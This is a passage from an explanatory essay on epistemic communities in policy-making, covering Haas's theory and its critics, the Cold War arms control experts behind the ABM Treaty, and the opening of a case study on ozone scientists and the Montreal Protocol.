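# Epistemic communities in AI policy: how small expert networks set government agendas

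## What an epistemic community is and how it gains influence

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem and what governments should do about it. Governments consult these experts when they are unsure how to act. Political scientists have used the idea to explain agreements on nuclear weapons, whaling, trade in services and the ozone layer. It also fits artificial intelligence well, because ministers and legislators must write rules for a technology that few of them are trained to judge.

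The idea of an epistemic community starts from the observation that, on technical matters, a government often cannot know what it wants until somebody has explained the problem. Many theories of international relations instead start from a government that already knows what it wants and bargains or fights for it. Suppose fish stocks collapse in a sea that several countries share, and one government wants the fish back. If foreign trawlers have caught too much, it should press its neighbours for lower quotas. If a new additive in ship fuel is poisoning the larvae, it should press for a ban, at some cost to its own ports. If the water has simply warmed, neither will help. The government cannot choose a negotiating position until someone tells it which explanation is true.

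The political scientist Peter Haas opened with this puzzle in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), the essay that gave the field its vocabulary. The essay introduced a set of case studies by several scholars, including his own on the ozone layer. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, traces the term "epistemic community" to the sociologist Burkart Holzner in 1968 and credits Haas's father, Ernst Haas, with bringing it into international relations.

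### The definition, and who falls outside it

Haas defined an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" who can also claim authority over knowledge that policymakers need. The members may come from different disciplines, and they need not be natural scientists. They share four things:

1. Principled beliefs, the values that give them a reason to act.
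2. Causal beliefs about what produces the problem and which actions would change it.
3. Notions of validity, meaning agreed standards for weighing evidence in their field.
4. A common policy enterprise: a set of practices that they direct at the problem, presumably in the conviction that people will be better off for it.

In the fishing case, an epistemic community might be a few dozen marine chemists in four countries. They think sea life deserves protection even when shipping has to pay for it, and they believe the fuel additive breaks down in sediment into a compound that kills larvae. They trust a controlled tank experiment over a skipper's logbook, and they want the additive off the market. The group's size is typical, since Haas expected the membership of an epistemic community to be small.

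The members of an epistemic community set its standards of validity. Ernst Haas had described communities that profess belief in tests of reality from outside the community. Peter Haas was more sceptical that any universal standard exists, so he relied instead on the tests that members apply to one another. He noted that outsiders might agree that such tests exist without being able to identify or evaluate them.

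To separate these communities from other groups that try to influence policy, Haas asked which kinds of belief the members of each group share.

| | Shared causal beliefs | No shared causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared principled beliefs** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **No shared principled beliefs** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, government agencies and coalitions of agencies |

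As a profession, economists share methods but have no single view of what policy should achieve. A smaller group, such as the followers of John Maynard Keynes, may form an epistemic community if its members work systematically for projects that their shared views support. Government agencies differ from both because they act largely to preserve their missions and budgets, though an expert can work in an agency without adopting its outlook.

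The cell for interest groups looks too simple, because many campaigns have a clear theory of what causes the harm they oppose. On Haas's account, the main difference is that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would not. Suppose chemists want an additive banned because they believe it kills larvae, and a fishermen's union supports the ban because it keeps cargo ships away from the fishing grounds. If larvae died just as fast in tanks without the additive, the chemists should stop asking for the ban, but the union would continue.

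This is the most demanding claim in the theory, and Haas asserts it more than he demonstrates it. Two pages later he describes what holds such communities together: institutional ties, informal networks, and moral support for people whose views are unpopular. He says these bonds inhibit members from recanting beliefs their colleagues share, which is in tension with the earlier claim. Perhaps a strong enough refutation overcomes loyalty, but only case studies can show how strong it has to be.

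Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, counted 638 publications across 54 disciplines that cited Haas's introduction, and found that few checked for the four shared elements in his definition. Most used the term loosely for any group of experts who advise on policy. Researchers therefore sometimes disagree about how much epistemic communities matter because they disagree about which groups to count.

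### How advice becomes policy

Haas names three main dynamics, which he calls uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. They are easier to follow as a sequence of events.

An epistemic community's influence begins with uncertainty, when the results of a government's choice depend on what other governments do and nobody can fully estimate the consequences. Officials can usually list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. Even so, they may not ask for help. Institutions tend to follow habit, and Haas thought that it often takes a crisis or shock to change this. In the fishing case, the government responds to the first poor season with a routine report and holds a cabinet meeting only after the second, when the nets are almost empty. Experts can also cause the shock themselves, when newspapers report a scientific finding that alarms both voters and ministers.

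Haas argues that a shock helps the experts because politicians then find it hard to act on self-interest. Leaders cannot easily tell who their allies will be or which course will keep them in office, and the standard procedures may have stopped working.

So the government looks for advice. The fisheries ministry has plenty of catch records but lacks an explanation of which process is killing the fish, what else that process affects, and what would follow from each possible response. The chemists have such an explanation, which includes their own assumptions about what counts as evidence.

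Their interpretation then narrows the options. If the additive is to blame, lower quotas will not bring the fish back, and restocking the sea wastes money. That leaves a ban, a limit on concentration, or filters on ships. The ministers still choose, but only from the three options the experts have given them. This is agenda setting, and Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider on it: "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power." The advice also changes what the government wants. It was about to accuse its neighbour of overfishing, but now it needs that neighbour's support against the shipping companies, including some of its own.

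Members of an epistemic community have more lasting influence when they take posts in ministries, regulators and international secretariats than when they give advice once, which is easy to forget. The fisheries ministry sets up an office for marine fuels and puts one of the chemists in charge. She writes the procedure for testing fuel samples, and inspectors still follow it after she retires. Adler and Haas (1992), in *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program*, held that such communities keep their influence mainly through the institutions they help to create. Dunlop cautions that once experts have settled into a bureaucracy and officials trust them, those officials may adopt their ideas from habit, without asking for the reasoning again.

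The last step is diffusion to other states. The chemists attend conferences and write papers with foreign colleagues, who advise their own ministries. The persuaded government also presses its neighbours directly. A small country with no marine chemists may adopt the testing procedure because it already exists and works. The network need not be international. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) credits an American community with a key role in creating a shared international practice of nuclear arms control.

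Any of these steps can fail, and a community can also succeed without producing an agreement. Haas notes that in talks on international commodity arrangements, new knowledge led to a consensus that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempt at coordination collapsed. For this reason, Dunlop warns against measuring influence by whether a treaty results. Experts are most active early, when officials are still working out what the problem is, and their effect on the final decision is usually indirect.

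### Objections and replies

Haas acknowledged that decision makers sometimes seek expert advice to justify a policy they have chosen for political reasons, or to excuse waiting. If the policy goes wrong, they can also spread the blame to the experts. Dunlop distinguishes a "governmental" type of community, whose members decision makers select to justify a decision already taken. In a milder version, politicians set the goal and let experts decide how to reach it. The Delors Committee, a group of monetary experts, worked out how the European Union could achieve a monetary union that its leaders already wanted. Dunlop's research on growth hormones and a biotechnology product for raising milk yields shows that selection can support opposite policies. Expert groups in the European Union and the United States interpreted the same evidence differently, and the two sides used them to justify their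 policies.

Haas replied that a community called in for political reasons may still impose its views and move policy towards goals that nobody in government had planned. The hormone case offers some support for this. Dunlop found that calculation dominated the early dealings between European Commission officials and their experts, but later gave way to socialisation as the officials absorbed the experts' outlook. Haas's reply still leaves open how often this happens. Dunlop's better suggestion is to ask separately who controls the ends of a policy and who controls the means. A committee that works out how to reach someone else's goal does have influence, though its members may overestimate it.

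Another criticism is that nobody can separate expertise from advocacy. Members of an epistemic community have values and a policy project by definition, so having an agenda cannot disqualify them. The political scientist Ronald Krebs, whose criticism Cross summarises, asks whether they might simply be pursuing their careers or reflecting their own country's culture and strategic interests. Dunlop cites survey research that gives this concern some support. It found that the left-right politics of nuclear scientists in the United States and Europe, and the country they lived in, helped explain which policies they preferred. Experts also form rival camps. In South Africa, two groups that each claimed expertise gave fundamentally different accounts of AIDS and recommended radically different policies.

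Haas defends the distinction with examples of experts who kept to their professional judgement when they had reasons to abandon it. Atmospheric scientists employed by industry stood by their findings even when these conflicted with their company's immediate economic needs. C. Everett Koop, the US Surgeon General, personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it publicly on medical grounds. These examples show that professional standards can keep experts from acting on their interests and convictions. However, they don't help outsiders predict whose standards will hold, and most experts never face such a clear test.

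The most damaging objection concerns power. Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, published alongside Haas's essay, describes an epistemic community as a natural coalition of "believers" who want to grow into a winning coalition by changing what the parties to a negotiation think they could agree on. They therefore exercise their influence through bargaining, but Sebenius found practically no theory of bargaining in Haas's approach. Bargaining involves much besides expertise, such as who can walk away, who can link one issue to another, and how the parties divide the gains. Even if the chemists convince every delegation that the additive kills larvae, the country with the largest merchant fleet may still get a ten-year exemption.

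Haas's own collection includes a similar warning in John Ikenberry's study of the British and American economists who helped to shape the economic settlement after the Second World War, which Haas treated as a limiting case. The experts could agree only in areas "removed from the political whirl", and Haas concluded that how far governments follow experts' preferences depends strongly on the distribution of power among states. He classed both these economists and the bank regulators in another of the studies as "epistemic-like" groups that did not meet the full definition. Earlier research on cooperation between government departments of different countries had similarly found that as an issue gained political importance, senior politicians took it over and the specialists' links weakened.

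Haas presented his approach as a supplement to theories of power. In his account, experts help decide what states want and which remedies they consider, while power does much to decide who prevails. Sebenius was open to combining the two, and thought that a theory of bargaining could incorporate the effects of shared beliefs. Emanuel Adler, who helped found the approach, now considers it incomplete, and argues in Faculti's *Epistemic communities of practice* (2023) that it neglected how knowledge, power and practice relate. Experts themselves may be slow to recognise the role of power. Löblová's *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making* (2018) says that public health experts tend to blame their own poor communication when governments ignore them, while political scientists look for other explanations in the policy process.

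### Cross's revision: cohesion and influence

By 2013 the theory had changed little in twenty years, and most studies looked at a single group of scientists or economists. Cross proposed asking how strong an epistemic community is rather than whether one exists. Her main hypothesis is that more internally cohesive communities are likely to have more influence on policy. When respected professionals give the same advice, they appear to have reached it through reasoning, and officials treat it as more legitimate.

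Cross measures cohesion by four features: how members are selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, whether they share professional norms, and whether they share a culture, meaning that they identify with one another. Each ranges from weak to strong, and a community does not need to be strong on all four. Informal meetings in small groups matter a good deal. A researcher can observe these features without knowing whether the group got its way, so the hypothesis is not circular.

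Cross's most vivid evidence comes from the European Union's military committees. The senior officers she interviewed, many of whom had similar training and overlapping careers, said they had little difficulty reaching consensus. When a government sends instructions that break with an agreement already reached, the senior officer often stays away and sends a deputy to read them out. This shows that the group is cohesive enough to make officers reluctant to deliver such orders themselves. It is weaker evidence that cohesion causes influence, because generals and ambassadors have access to power anyway. Cross leaves that hypothesis for comparative research to test.

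The revision also loosens several of Haas's conditions. Cross treats uncertainty as the normal state of world politics, so experts are at work all the time, not only in crises. A crisis makes officials more likely to consult experts, but not necessarily to follow their advice. Experts inside government can also form a community, provided they act beyond their formal duties. Their knowledge need not be scientific, so diplomats, judges and religious leaders qualify if society recognises their expertise. This usefully widens the range of cases, but if authority rests on recognition and requires no proof, experts become even harder to distinguish from advocates.

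### Influence is not accuracy

Haas acknowledged that his theory concerned the political influence of experts, not the correctness of their advice. A consensus consists of beliefs that experts accept, and he hoped these would become more accurate over time as specialists debated them, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees that. After a shock, a confident interpretation and a well-placed official can help a mistaken theory spread from one government to another, just as they can a sound one.

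Cross gives the example of cholera. Scientists long disagreed about whether a microbe or foul vapours caused the disease, and governments adopted international sanitary guidelines only once the scientists had settled the question in the 1890s. The scientists were right, but it was their agreement that allowed governments to act. If they had agreed on foul vapours instead, governments might have acted just as confidently.

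Cohesion makes the problem worse. Cross observes that strong social ties can help a community overcome internal differences and so become more persuasive to outsiders. But some of those differences may have involved errors that a less friendly group would have kept arguing about. Researchers have also explored this danger with models of how beliefs spread through networks. Some subjects also have no decisive test. The arms controllers in Adler's study, for example, worked from abstract models of a nuclear war that had never happened.

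Researchers therefore need to ask in every case what would have happened without the experts. Haas recommended tracing who advised whom and when, identifying the credible alternatives that the experts' influence closed off, and comparing countries with and without an active community, as well as periods before and after it became involved. Dunlop calls such counterfactual analysis valuable and underused. Suppose a country bans an additive on the advice of marine chemists. The chemists deserve less credit for the ban if neighbouring countries without such advice banned the additive in the same year because it was also making dockworkers ill.

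A tank experiment, which takes one season, could have shown the chemists wrong. Someone outside their circle would have to be able to run it, and the ministry would have to hear about the result even if the head of the marine fuels office disliked it.

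## Nuclear arms control experts, 1955 to 1972

The experts who advised American presidents on how to avoid nuclear war could not test their ideas by experiment. They relied on models, intelligence estimates and guesses about how a frightened opponent would behave. Yet the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, followed the experts' reasoning closely. Each country promised to leave nearly all of its people undefended against the other's missiles.

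Adler traces the main idea behind this bargain through five steps: American experts devised it, the US government chose it over rival ideas, the government then kept to it, contacts of many kinds spread it to the Soviet Union, and the two governments wrote it into a treaty. Most earlier studies had concentrated on expert networks that crossed borders, but Adler's experts were a national group. Their ideas spread internationally largely because a powerful government based its negotiations on them.

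### How fear of attack can cause war

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each knows that the other might shoot out of fear, and that the other is thinking the same about him. Schelling asked whether the same reasoning could lead two rational adversaries into war.

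Schelling wanted to model how fear of attack gradually feeds on itself, but his first model failed to do this, as *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson 2019) explains in a reconstruction of the mathematics. In this simple game, each side either attacks or holds back. Peace is the best outcome for both, but striking first is better than waiting to be attacked. Suppose a government values peace at 100, a successful first strike at 60, a simultaneous exchange at 20 and an unanswered enemy attack at 0. If it thinks the enemy will attack with probability *p*, holding back is worth 100(1 − *p*) on average, and attacking is worth 60(1 − *p*) + 20*p*. Attacking becomes the better choice only when *p* rises above two-thirds. A little more fear therefore changes nothing until *p* crosses that threshold, when both sides attack.

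So he moved the danger from the decision to the warning system. A radar sensitive enough to catch every real attack will sometimes mistake seagulls for bombers. Each side therefore runs some risk of attacking by mistake, and the more it fears the other, the more sensitive it makes its radar and the higher that risk climbs. The other side notices and adjusts its own radar. Call the two probabilities of mistaken attack *B*ᵣ and *B*𝒸. Schelling's condition for a stable outcome was that the two sides' responses to each other, multiplied together, come to less than one:

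(d*B*ᵣ/d*B*𝒸) × (d*B*𝒸/d*B*ᵣ) < 1

The first term is how much side R raises its probability when C's goes up, and the second is how much C raises its own when R's goes up. If each side raises its probability by half of any rise in the other's, the product is 0.25. An incident that initially adds one percentage point to R's probability then raises it by 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.33 points, in total. If each side responds with 1.2 times the other's rise, the product is 1.44 and the fear keeps growing.

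Strategists soon attached a practical rule to this idea, which was to put missiles in hardened silos or on submarines. An enemy who struck first would then still suffer retaliation, so neither side would gain much by rushing to attack. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, pointed out that this fitted badly with traditional disarmament. Weapons that could destroy cities but not the enemy's missiles were now safer, because they gave nobody a reason to shoot first. He compared the resulting stand-off to an exchange of hostages.

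Schelling's *The strategy of conflict* (1980), first published in 1960, warns that a cap on missile numbers, usually thought to make both sides safer, might do harm when the danger is surprise attack. Suppose each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. If both sides own 20, a first strike leaves the victim with about 10, which may be too few to deter an attack. If both own 200, it leaves about 100.

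Missile defences looked worst under this reasoning. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and one side builds interceptors that can stop 100. The interceptors hardly matter against a full attack, since 900 missiles get through. But if their owner strikes first and destroys 900 missiles on the ground, the interceptors can stop the remaining 100. The defence is worth most to a country that starts the war, and in a crisis both sides know this. The obvious reply is to build more missiles, so the defence also speeds up the arms race. Most senior American officers thought such theories "odd", according to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes. The theories seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps leave its cities undefended even if it became able to protect them.

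### The experts and the alarm after Sputnik

Adler describes the arms control community as several factions that had common ground against their rivals. Much of the theory came from economists and mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, which did research under contract to the US Air Force. The President's Science Advisory Committee gave the community access to the White House. Its members included James Killian and Jerome Wiesner of MIT and the Harvard chemist George Kistiakowsky. Experience in a wartime laboratory was a useful qualification for this work. A circle of academics around Harvard and MIT held seminars on arms limitation in the late 1950s and knew people at RAND and on the committee.

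RAND had reached a consensus on surprise attack well before Schelling wrote. A team under the mathematician Albert Wohlstetter had studied how easily a first strike could destroy American bombers on their runways, and in 1956 it recommended getting them into the air within minutes of an alarm. Few people outside RAND were as worried. Wohlstetter's essay *The Delicate Balance of Terror* lists many eminent people, including Winston Churchill and Henry Kissinger, who held that nuclear weapons on both sides made all-out war nearly obsolete.

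In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead. This was the kind of shock Haas thought experts needed. The Gaither Committee, a presidential panel already at work when Sputnik launched, recommended that bombers be ready to take off within 7 to 22 minutes, depending on the base. By then, the commander of the bomber force was putting up to a third of his aircraft on fifteen-minute alert.

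The remedy created a new danger. Under a procedure called "fail-safe", bombers would take off on an ambiguous warning, fly to a set point and go on to their targets only if they received a further order. Wohlstetter himself wrote that "responding to ambiguous evidence means responding to false alarms". When the Air Force briefed the National Security Council on the plan in April 1958, the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, saw at once that Soviet radar operators might not know the bombers were going to turn back. That same month the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, complained about press reports that American bombers had taken off in response to meteorites and birds. The Gaither panel had called for urgent study of how either side might misjudge whether an attack was under way, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*.

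The alarm also concerned a missile force that barely existed. Kistiakowsky, a scientific adviser to Dwight Eisenhower, came home from talks with Soviet experts at the end of 1958 convinced that they already had operational long-range missiles, contrary to the best American intelligence estimates. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, the president accepted the possibility but questioned the missiles' numbers and accuracy, and he thought the Soviet Union would need at least a few more years before it could stop fearing retaliation. Eisenhower's judgment proved better than Kistiakowsky's, as American intelligence put the number of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers at between 10 and 25 in September 1961.

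Still, working on the Gaither study led Wiesner, its staff director, to conclude that no defence effort could really protect the American population in a major nuclear war, and he turned to arms control.

### A failed conference and a successful journal issue

American and Soviet experts first discussed these questions formally at the Surprise Attack Conference, which opened in Geneva in November 1958. That summer, Dulles had asked Killian, the president's science adviser, for measures that might lessen the danger of surprise attack or accidental war (*Letter From John Foster Dulles to Killian*). Killian replied in *Letter From Killian to John Foster Dulles* that the technical side of the subject would not stay separate from the political and military side. Washington nevertheless instructed its delegation to keep to technical and military matters.

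The talks were deadlocked over the agenda from the first day and ended after less than six weeks with no date for another meeting. The N.Z. Press Association's *Conference at Geneva* reported a Soviet minister's charge that the West had used the talks to prepare a surprise attack. The Soviets had offered inspection within 800 kilometres on either side of the dividing line in Europe, which the Americans saw as a way to keep inspectors away from the missiles.

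The American experts learned a fair amount from the conference, though. Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower that he had argued for inspection in public while coming to distrust it in private. Inspectors would show the Soviet Union where American forces were and how well they were protected, and if the system then failed to give warning, the United States would be worse off than before. He and his colleagues decided that inspection made sense only together with limits on weapons, because observers would then have ample time to count missiles and aircraft and would not have to detect an attack in its first minutes. William Foster, who led the delegation, drew a similar conclusion in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among John Foster Dulles, Department of State Officials*. He added that Soviet secrecy was a military asset, since hiding a missile base protected it much as concrete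 would. In *Letter From Killian to Herter*, Killian then passed on the science advisers' demand for deeper study of arms limitation.

Much of that study became public in autumn 1960 in *Arms Control*, a special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Wiesner chaired its board. In his foreword he wrote that there was little to read about arms control because hardly anyone had worked on it, and he rejected the usual excuse that secrecy prevented public discussion. Most contributors had discussed their drafts with about forty other specialists at a closed conference that May. The publishers brought out an enlarged edition in early 1961, sold all 20,000 copies and printed more, which Adler describes in his notes as unprecedented for such a specialised work.

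The issue published a range of views. Its contributors included Herman Kahn, the RAND strategist who wrote about surviving nuclear war, and Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb. Wohlstetter attended the conference. One of the twenty essays argued for unilateral disarmament. But the experts were already shaping their work to what the government could accept. The editor, Gerald Holton, explained that he had asked for American points of view partly because any treaty would have to satisfy US policy advisers and the Senate.

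### Posts, a hotline and the fight over missile defence

John F. Kennedy's election brought many of these people into office. Wiesner became science adviser. Harold Brown, Paul Nitze and Henry Rowen, who had all attended the Academy's conference, took senior Pentagon jobs in 1961. Congress created an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that September. Schelling stayed outside as a consultant, and his advice could be hawkish. When the Soviet Union demanded in 1961 that Western forces leave Berlin, he argued in a paper for the White House that if Kennedy used nuclear weapons there at all, he should use a few, to impress on Soviet leaders that the war might get out of hand.

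The 1963 hotline is the simplest case of theory becoming practice. Schelling was an early advocate of a direct link between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some messages between Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and eight months later the two governments agreed to install a teleprinter line. In Schelling's model, a leader who can explain a stray bomber within minutes weakens the other side's response to it. The crisis alone might have produced the same agreement, since the delays had shown why a faster line would be useful.

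Missile defence was a much harder test, because the armed forces and many members of Congress wanted it. Wiesner and Herbert York, a former head of Pentagon research, argued in a 1964 article that more weapons could not increase security. Nitze called the article "dirty pool". The Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, took up the argument and warned of an "action-reaction phenomenon" in which each side's precautions drive the other's. Even so, in September 1967 he announced Sentinel, a limited system officially intended to protect against China, with fifteen sites in the continental United States and others in Hawaii and Alaska.

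Residents near the planned Sentinel sites objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors nearby, and scientists helped them make the case. In 1969 Richard Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used the same components mainly to defend missile silos. This was awkward for the experts, because Safeguard's supporters used the experts' own argument that protecting the weapons needed for retaliation makes war less likely. Opponents answered that the system would not work well and might be expanded to defend cities.

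Dozens of scientists testified or lobbied. That August the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard, and Vice-President Spiro Agnew added a vote against the amendment. It failed, but after such a close vote no president could assume that Congress would pay for a larger system.

### How the idea reached Moscow

Soviet scientists first heard the American argument at the Pugwash conferences, private meetings that had brought together scientists from both blocs since 1957. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann and Jack Ruina, an engineer who had directed Pentagon research, presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at a session in Udaipur, India, in early 1964. A smaller Soviet-American group around the Harvard chemist Paul Doty met for ten years from 1965. Neither had any immediate visible effect on policy. In November 1964 the Soviet army paraded what looked like an interceptor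 missile, which Western analysts called Galosh.

In June 1967 Lyndon Johnson and McNamara put the case directly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin was indignant and told them, in effect, that defence was moral and attack was not. Many American senators shared this common-sense view.

By the time the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, the Soviet Union had become willing to limit missile defences. Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation, later published a Soviet statement from the opening round that starting a nuclear war would amount to suicide, because the victim could always strike back. The treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site.

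Adler's evidence that Soviet experts learned this from the Americans comes from Soviet articles, a book by Georgi Arbatov, who ran Moscow's institute for American studies, and what Soviet specialists told him. The dates fit his account fairly well. RAND analysts in the early 1960s had found Soviet military planners uninterested in technical arms control, and a flurry of Soviet articles on possible changes of doctrine followed in 1964 and 1965. But those dates would fit an internal debate after the Cuban crisis and Khrushchev's fall just as well. The Soviets also had expertise of their own. Kistiakowsky noticed in 1958 that their experts spotted the weak points in American proposals instantly, and he believed that a strong Soviet team had worked on disarmament since the end of the Second World War. Specialists who had spent years with Americans also had good reason to remember those meetings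 as important.

### Experts, Congress and the search for advantage

Later historians give the theory less credit than Adler does. James Cameron argues in *The Double Game* (2017) that Nixon never came to see mutual vulnerability as desirable. Nixon wanted missile defences and a nuclear advantage, but a Congress tired of Vietnam and of military spending would not pay for them, so he bargained away a system he was likely to lose. Brendan Rittenhouse Green argues in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) that American leaders doubted the nuclear balance was stable and used arms control to steer the competition towards technical quality, where the United States was ahead.

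Adler himself lists other Soviet motives for signing. Soviet leaders saw that the Americans were well ahead in technology and about to put several warheads on each missile. They also wanted to formalize their equality with the United States in a treaty, improve relations with the West and free up money for the civilian economy.

All this weakens the claim that experts caused the treaty, though some of it still depends on them. Senators who wanted to resist the Pentagon needed reasons, and scientists supplied them. The political scientist Michael Brenner, whom Adler quotes, thought the scientists' testimony discredited the simple equation of more arms with more security. Cost can explain why two governments would each decline to build an expensive system that might not work. It is a weaker explanation for why they agreed, in a treaty of unlimited duration, never to defend their whole territory,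 while the accompanying agreement on offensive missiles ran for only five years and did not limit the number of warheads. A negotiator who thought like Kosygin at Glassboro would have limited the missiles first. Green's argument partly explains the stricter limits on defences, since they suited a country that wanted its new warheads to get through. On balance, the experts probably deserve more credit for what the treaty contained than for Nixon's decision to sign one at all.

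Wilson challenges the account of where the idea came from, arguing that the policy was older than the theory that later justified it. He followed Wohlstetter's drafts line by line. The proposals to protect the bombers dated from the mid-1950s, but the word "stability" entered Wohlstetter's notes only in May 1958, just after Schelling's paper had circulated at RAND. In September Wohlstetter wrote that the balance was "unstable", crossed the word out, and then described the effort needed for "a stable equilibrium". Schelling had borrowed his method from the economic models of his youth and apparently knew little about protecting missiles.

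In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), Wilson said that the advisers represented powerful institutions, including weapons contractors, always argued for more research and development, and dismissed disarmament as utopian. The Publishers Weekly review of his book, *Strange Stability*, adds that the advisers had a financial incentive to escalate the arms race.

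The ABM fight fits Wilson's account better than it first appears to, even though Wiesner and York spent years opposing a weapon that contractors badly wanted to build. The main amendment against Safeguard would have stopped deployment but left money for research, and the treaty let both countries keep developing defences at their test ranges. The arms controllers won a real restraint that did little harm to the laboratories.

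### A science without a war

Political leaders, like the experts, had no nuclear war to judge by, and Adler thinks the experts gained authority because their models looked scientific. Haas's test of whether experts change their views when the evidence contradicts them was of little use here, because only a nuclear war could have provided decisive evidence.

The theory could also become true partly because governments believed it. A government that builds missile defences will frighten its opponent, whatever it intended, if both believe that such defences signal an intention to strike first, but the same interceptors may cause no alarm if neither believes this. Schelling saw a similar effect in the tradition of not using nuclear weapons. He told Congress in 1969, in testimony that Adler reproduces, that expectations of non-use were "somewhat self confirming" and grew stronger every year. This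 effect is a good reason to teach the theory to an opponent, but it also means that decades without a nuclear war cannot show that the theory was correct.

The experts lacked data, and they faced persistent opponents. Kahn complained that the debate was one-sided because about ninety per cent of the scientists who spoke publicly on defence opposed ABM. Teller wanted defences built. Wohlstetter, whose work had done much to spread the fear of surprise attack, testified in favour of Safeguard and accused the MIT scientist George Rathjens of miscalculating how many American missiles would survive a Soviet strike. Rathjens had estimated that about a quarter would survive, while Wohlstetter put the figure nearer a twentieth. The professional society for operations research investigated at Wohlstetter's request, and in 1971 it largely sided with him.

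The quarrel was bitter, but it made both men state their assumptions about accuracy, warhead yield and the hardness of silos, which other specialists could then check. It did not settle whether the country should build Safeguard, because that depended on how Soviet leaders would react, which neither man could calculate.

### The treaties after 1972

The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in June 2002. George W. Bush argued that it prevented a defence against terrorists and small hostile states. The stability theory implied that Russia would respond by building up its offensive forces, which was partly correct. Russia renounced another arms treaty, START II, the next day. It also developed new weapons to evade defences, which Vladimir Putin presented in 2018 as a response to the American withdrawal. But both countries kept cutting their deployed strategic warheads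 for more than a decade. New START, the last treaty that limited those forces, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. A year earlier, Donald Trump had ordered a missile shield for the whole United States, against major powers as well as small ones, which the ABM Treaty would have forbidden.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas drew on the nuclear record, including Adler's study, in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019). He argued that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions adopt them, and that organised communities of experts can set arms control in motion. He also warned that many military AI systems will remain prone to accidents that nobody can design out, which makes promises of "meaningful human control" over them largely inadequate. Experts in the 1950s faced a version of this problem, since under the fail-safe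 procedure a flock of birds on a radar screen could send bombers with human crews towards the Soviet Union.

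## Ozone scientists and the Montreal Protocol

Unlike the arms controllers, scientists who studied the ozone layer got a decisive test of their theory. In 1985, readings from an Antarctic research station showed a seasonal loss of ozone. Many of the scientists had already spent a decade urging governments to restrict the industrial chemicals they blamed for depleting ozone, and in 1987 governments agreed to do so in the Montreal Protocol. The protocol is probably the best-known success in the literature on epistemic communities, although none of the experts' models had predicted the Antarctic loss.

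### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage DNA and cause skin cancer. Scientists measure it in Dobson units, each equal to a layer of pure ozone a hundredth of a millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. A typical reading is about 300, which is a layer only about three millimetres thick.

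Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which came into use in the 1930s, seemed harmless because they are not toxic, do not burn and react with almost nothing. Manufacturers put them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and cleaned circuit boards with them. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone of the University of Michigan worked out that chlorine could destroy ozone in a chain reaction, but they knew of hardly any chlorine in the stratosphere. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, identified CFCs as a source. Their hypothesis had four steps:

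1. CFCs survive in the lower atmosphere, where rain does not wash them out, and drift slowly up to the stratosphere.
2. Strong ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom can then repeat the reaction, destroying many thousands of ozone molecules before it forms a stable compound.

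The fourth step needs loose oxygen atoms, which are common only in the upper stratosphere. Modellers therefore expected to see the damage first at a height of about 40 kilometres, where there is little ozone to lose. According to *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, by the NASA scientists Bhartia and McPeters (2018), the consensus forecast was that global average total ozone would fall by only about 1 per cent per decade.

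### From spray cans to a treaty

Molina and Rowland campaigned on their own findings. At a press conference with an environmental group, they warned that a 10 per cent loss of ozone could cause 80,000 more skin cancers a year in the United States, and they called for a ban on CFCs in cosmetic and household sprays. A trade magazine, *Aerosol Age*, suggested that they were Soviet agents (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). But some companies saw a commercial opportunity. SC Johnson switched to other propellants and advertised the change, and most American firms had followed by the time the US government banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978. Canada and Sweden also passed bans, while most of Europe kept using them.

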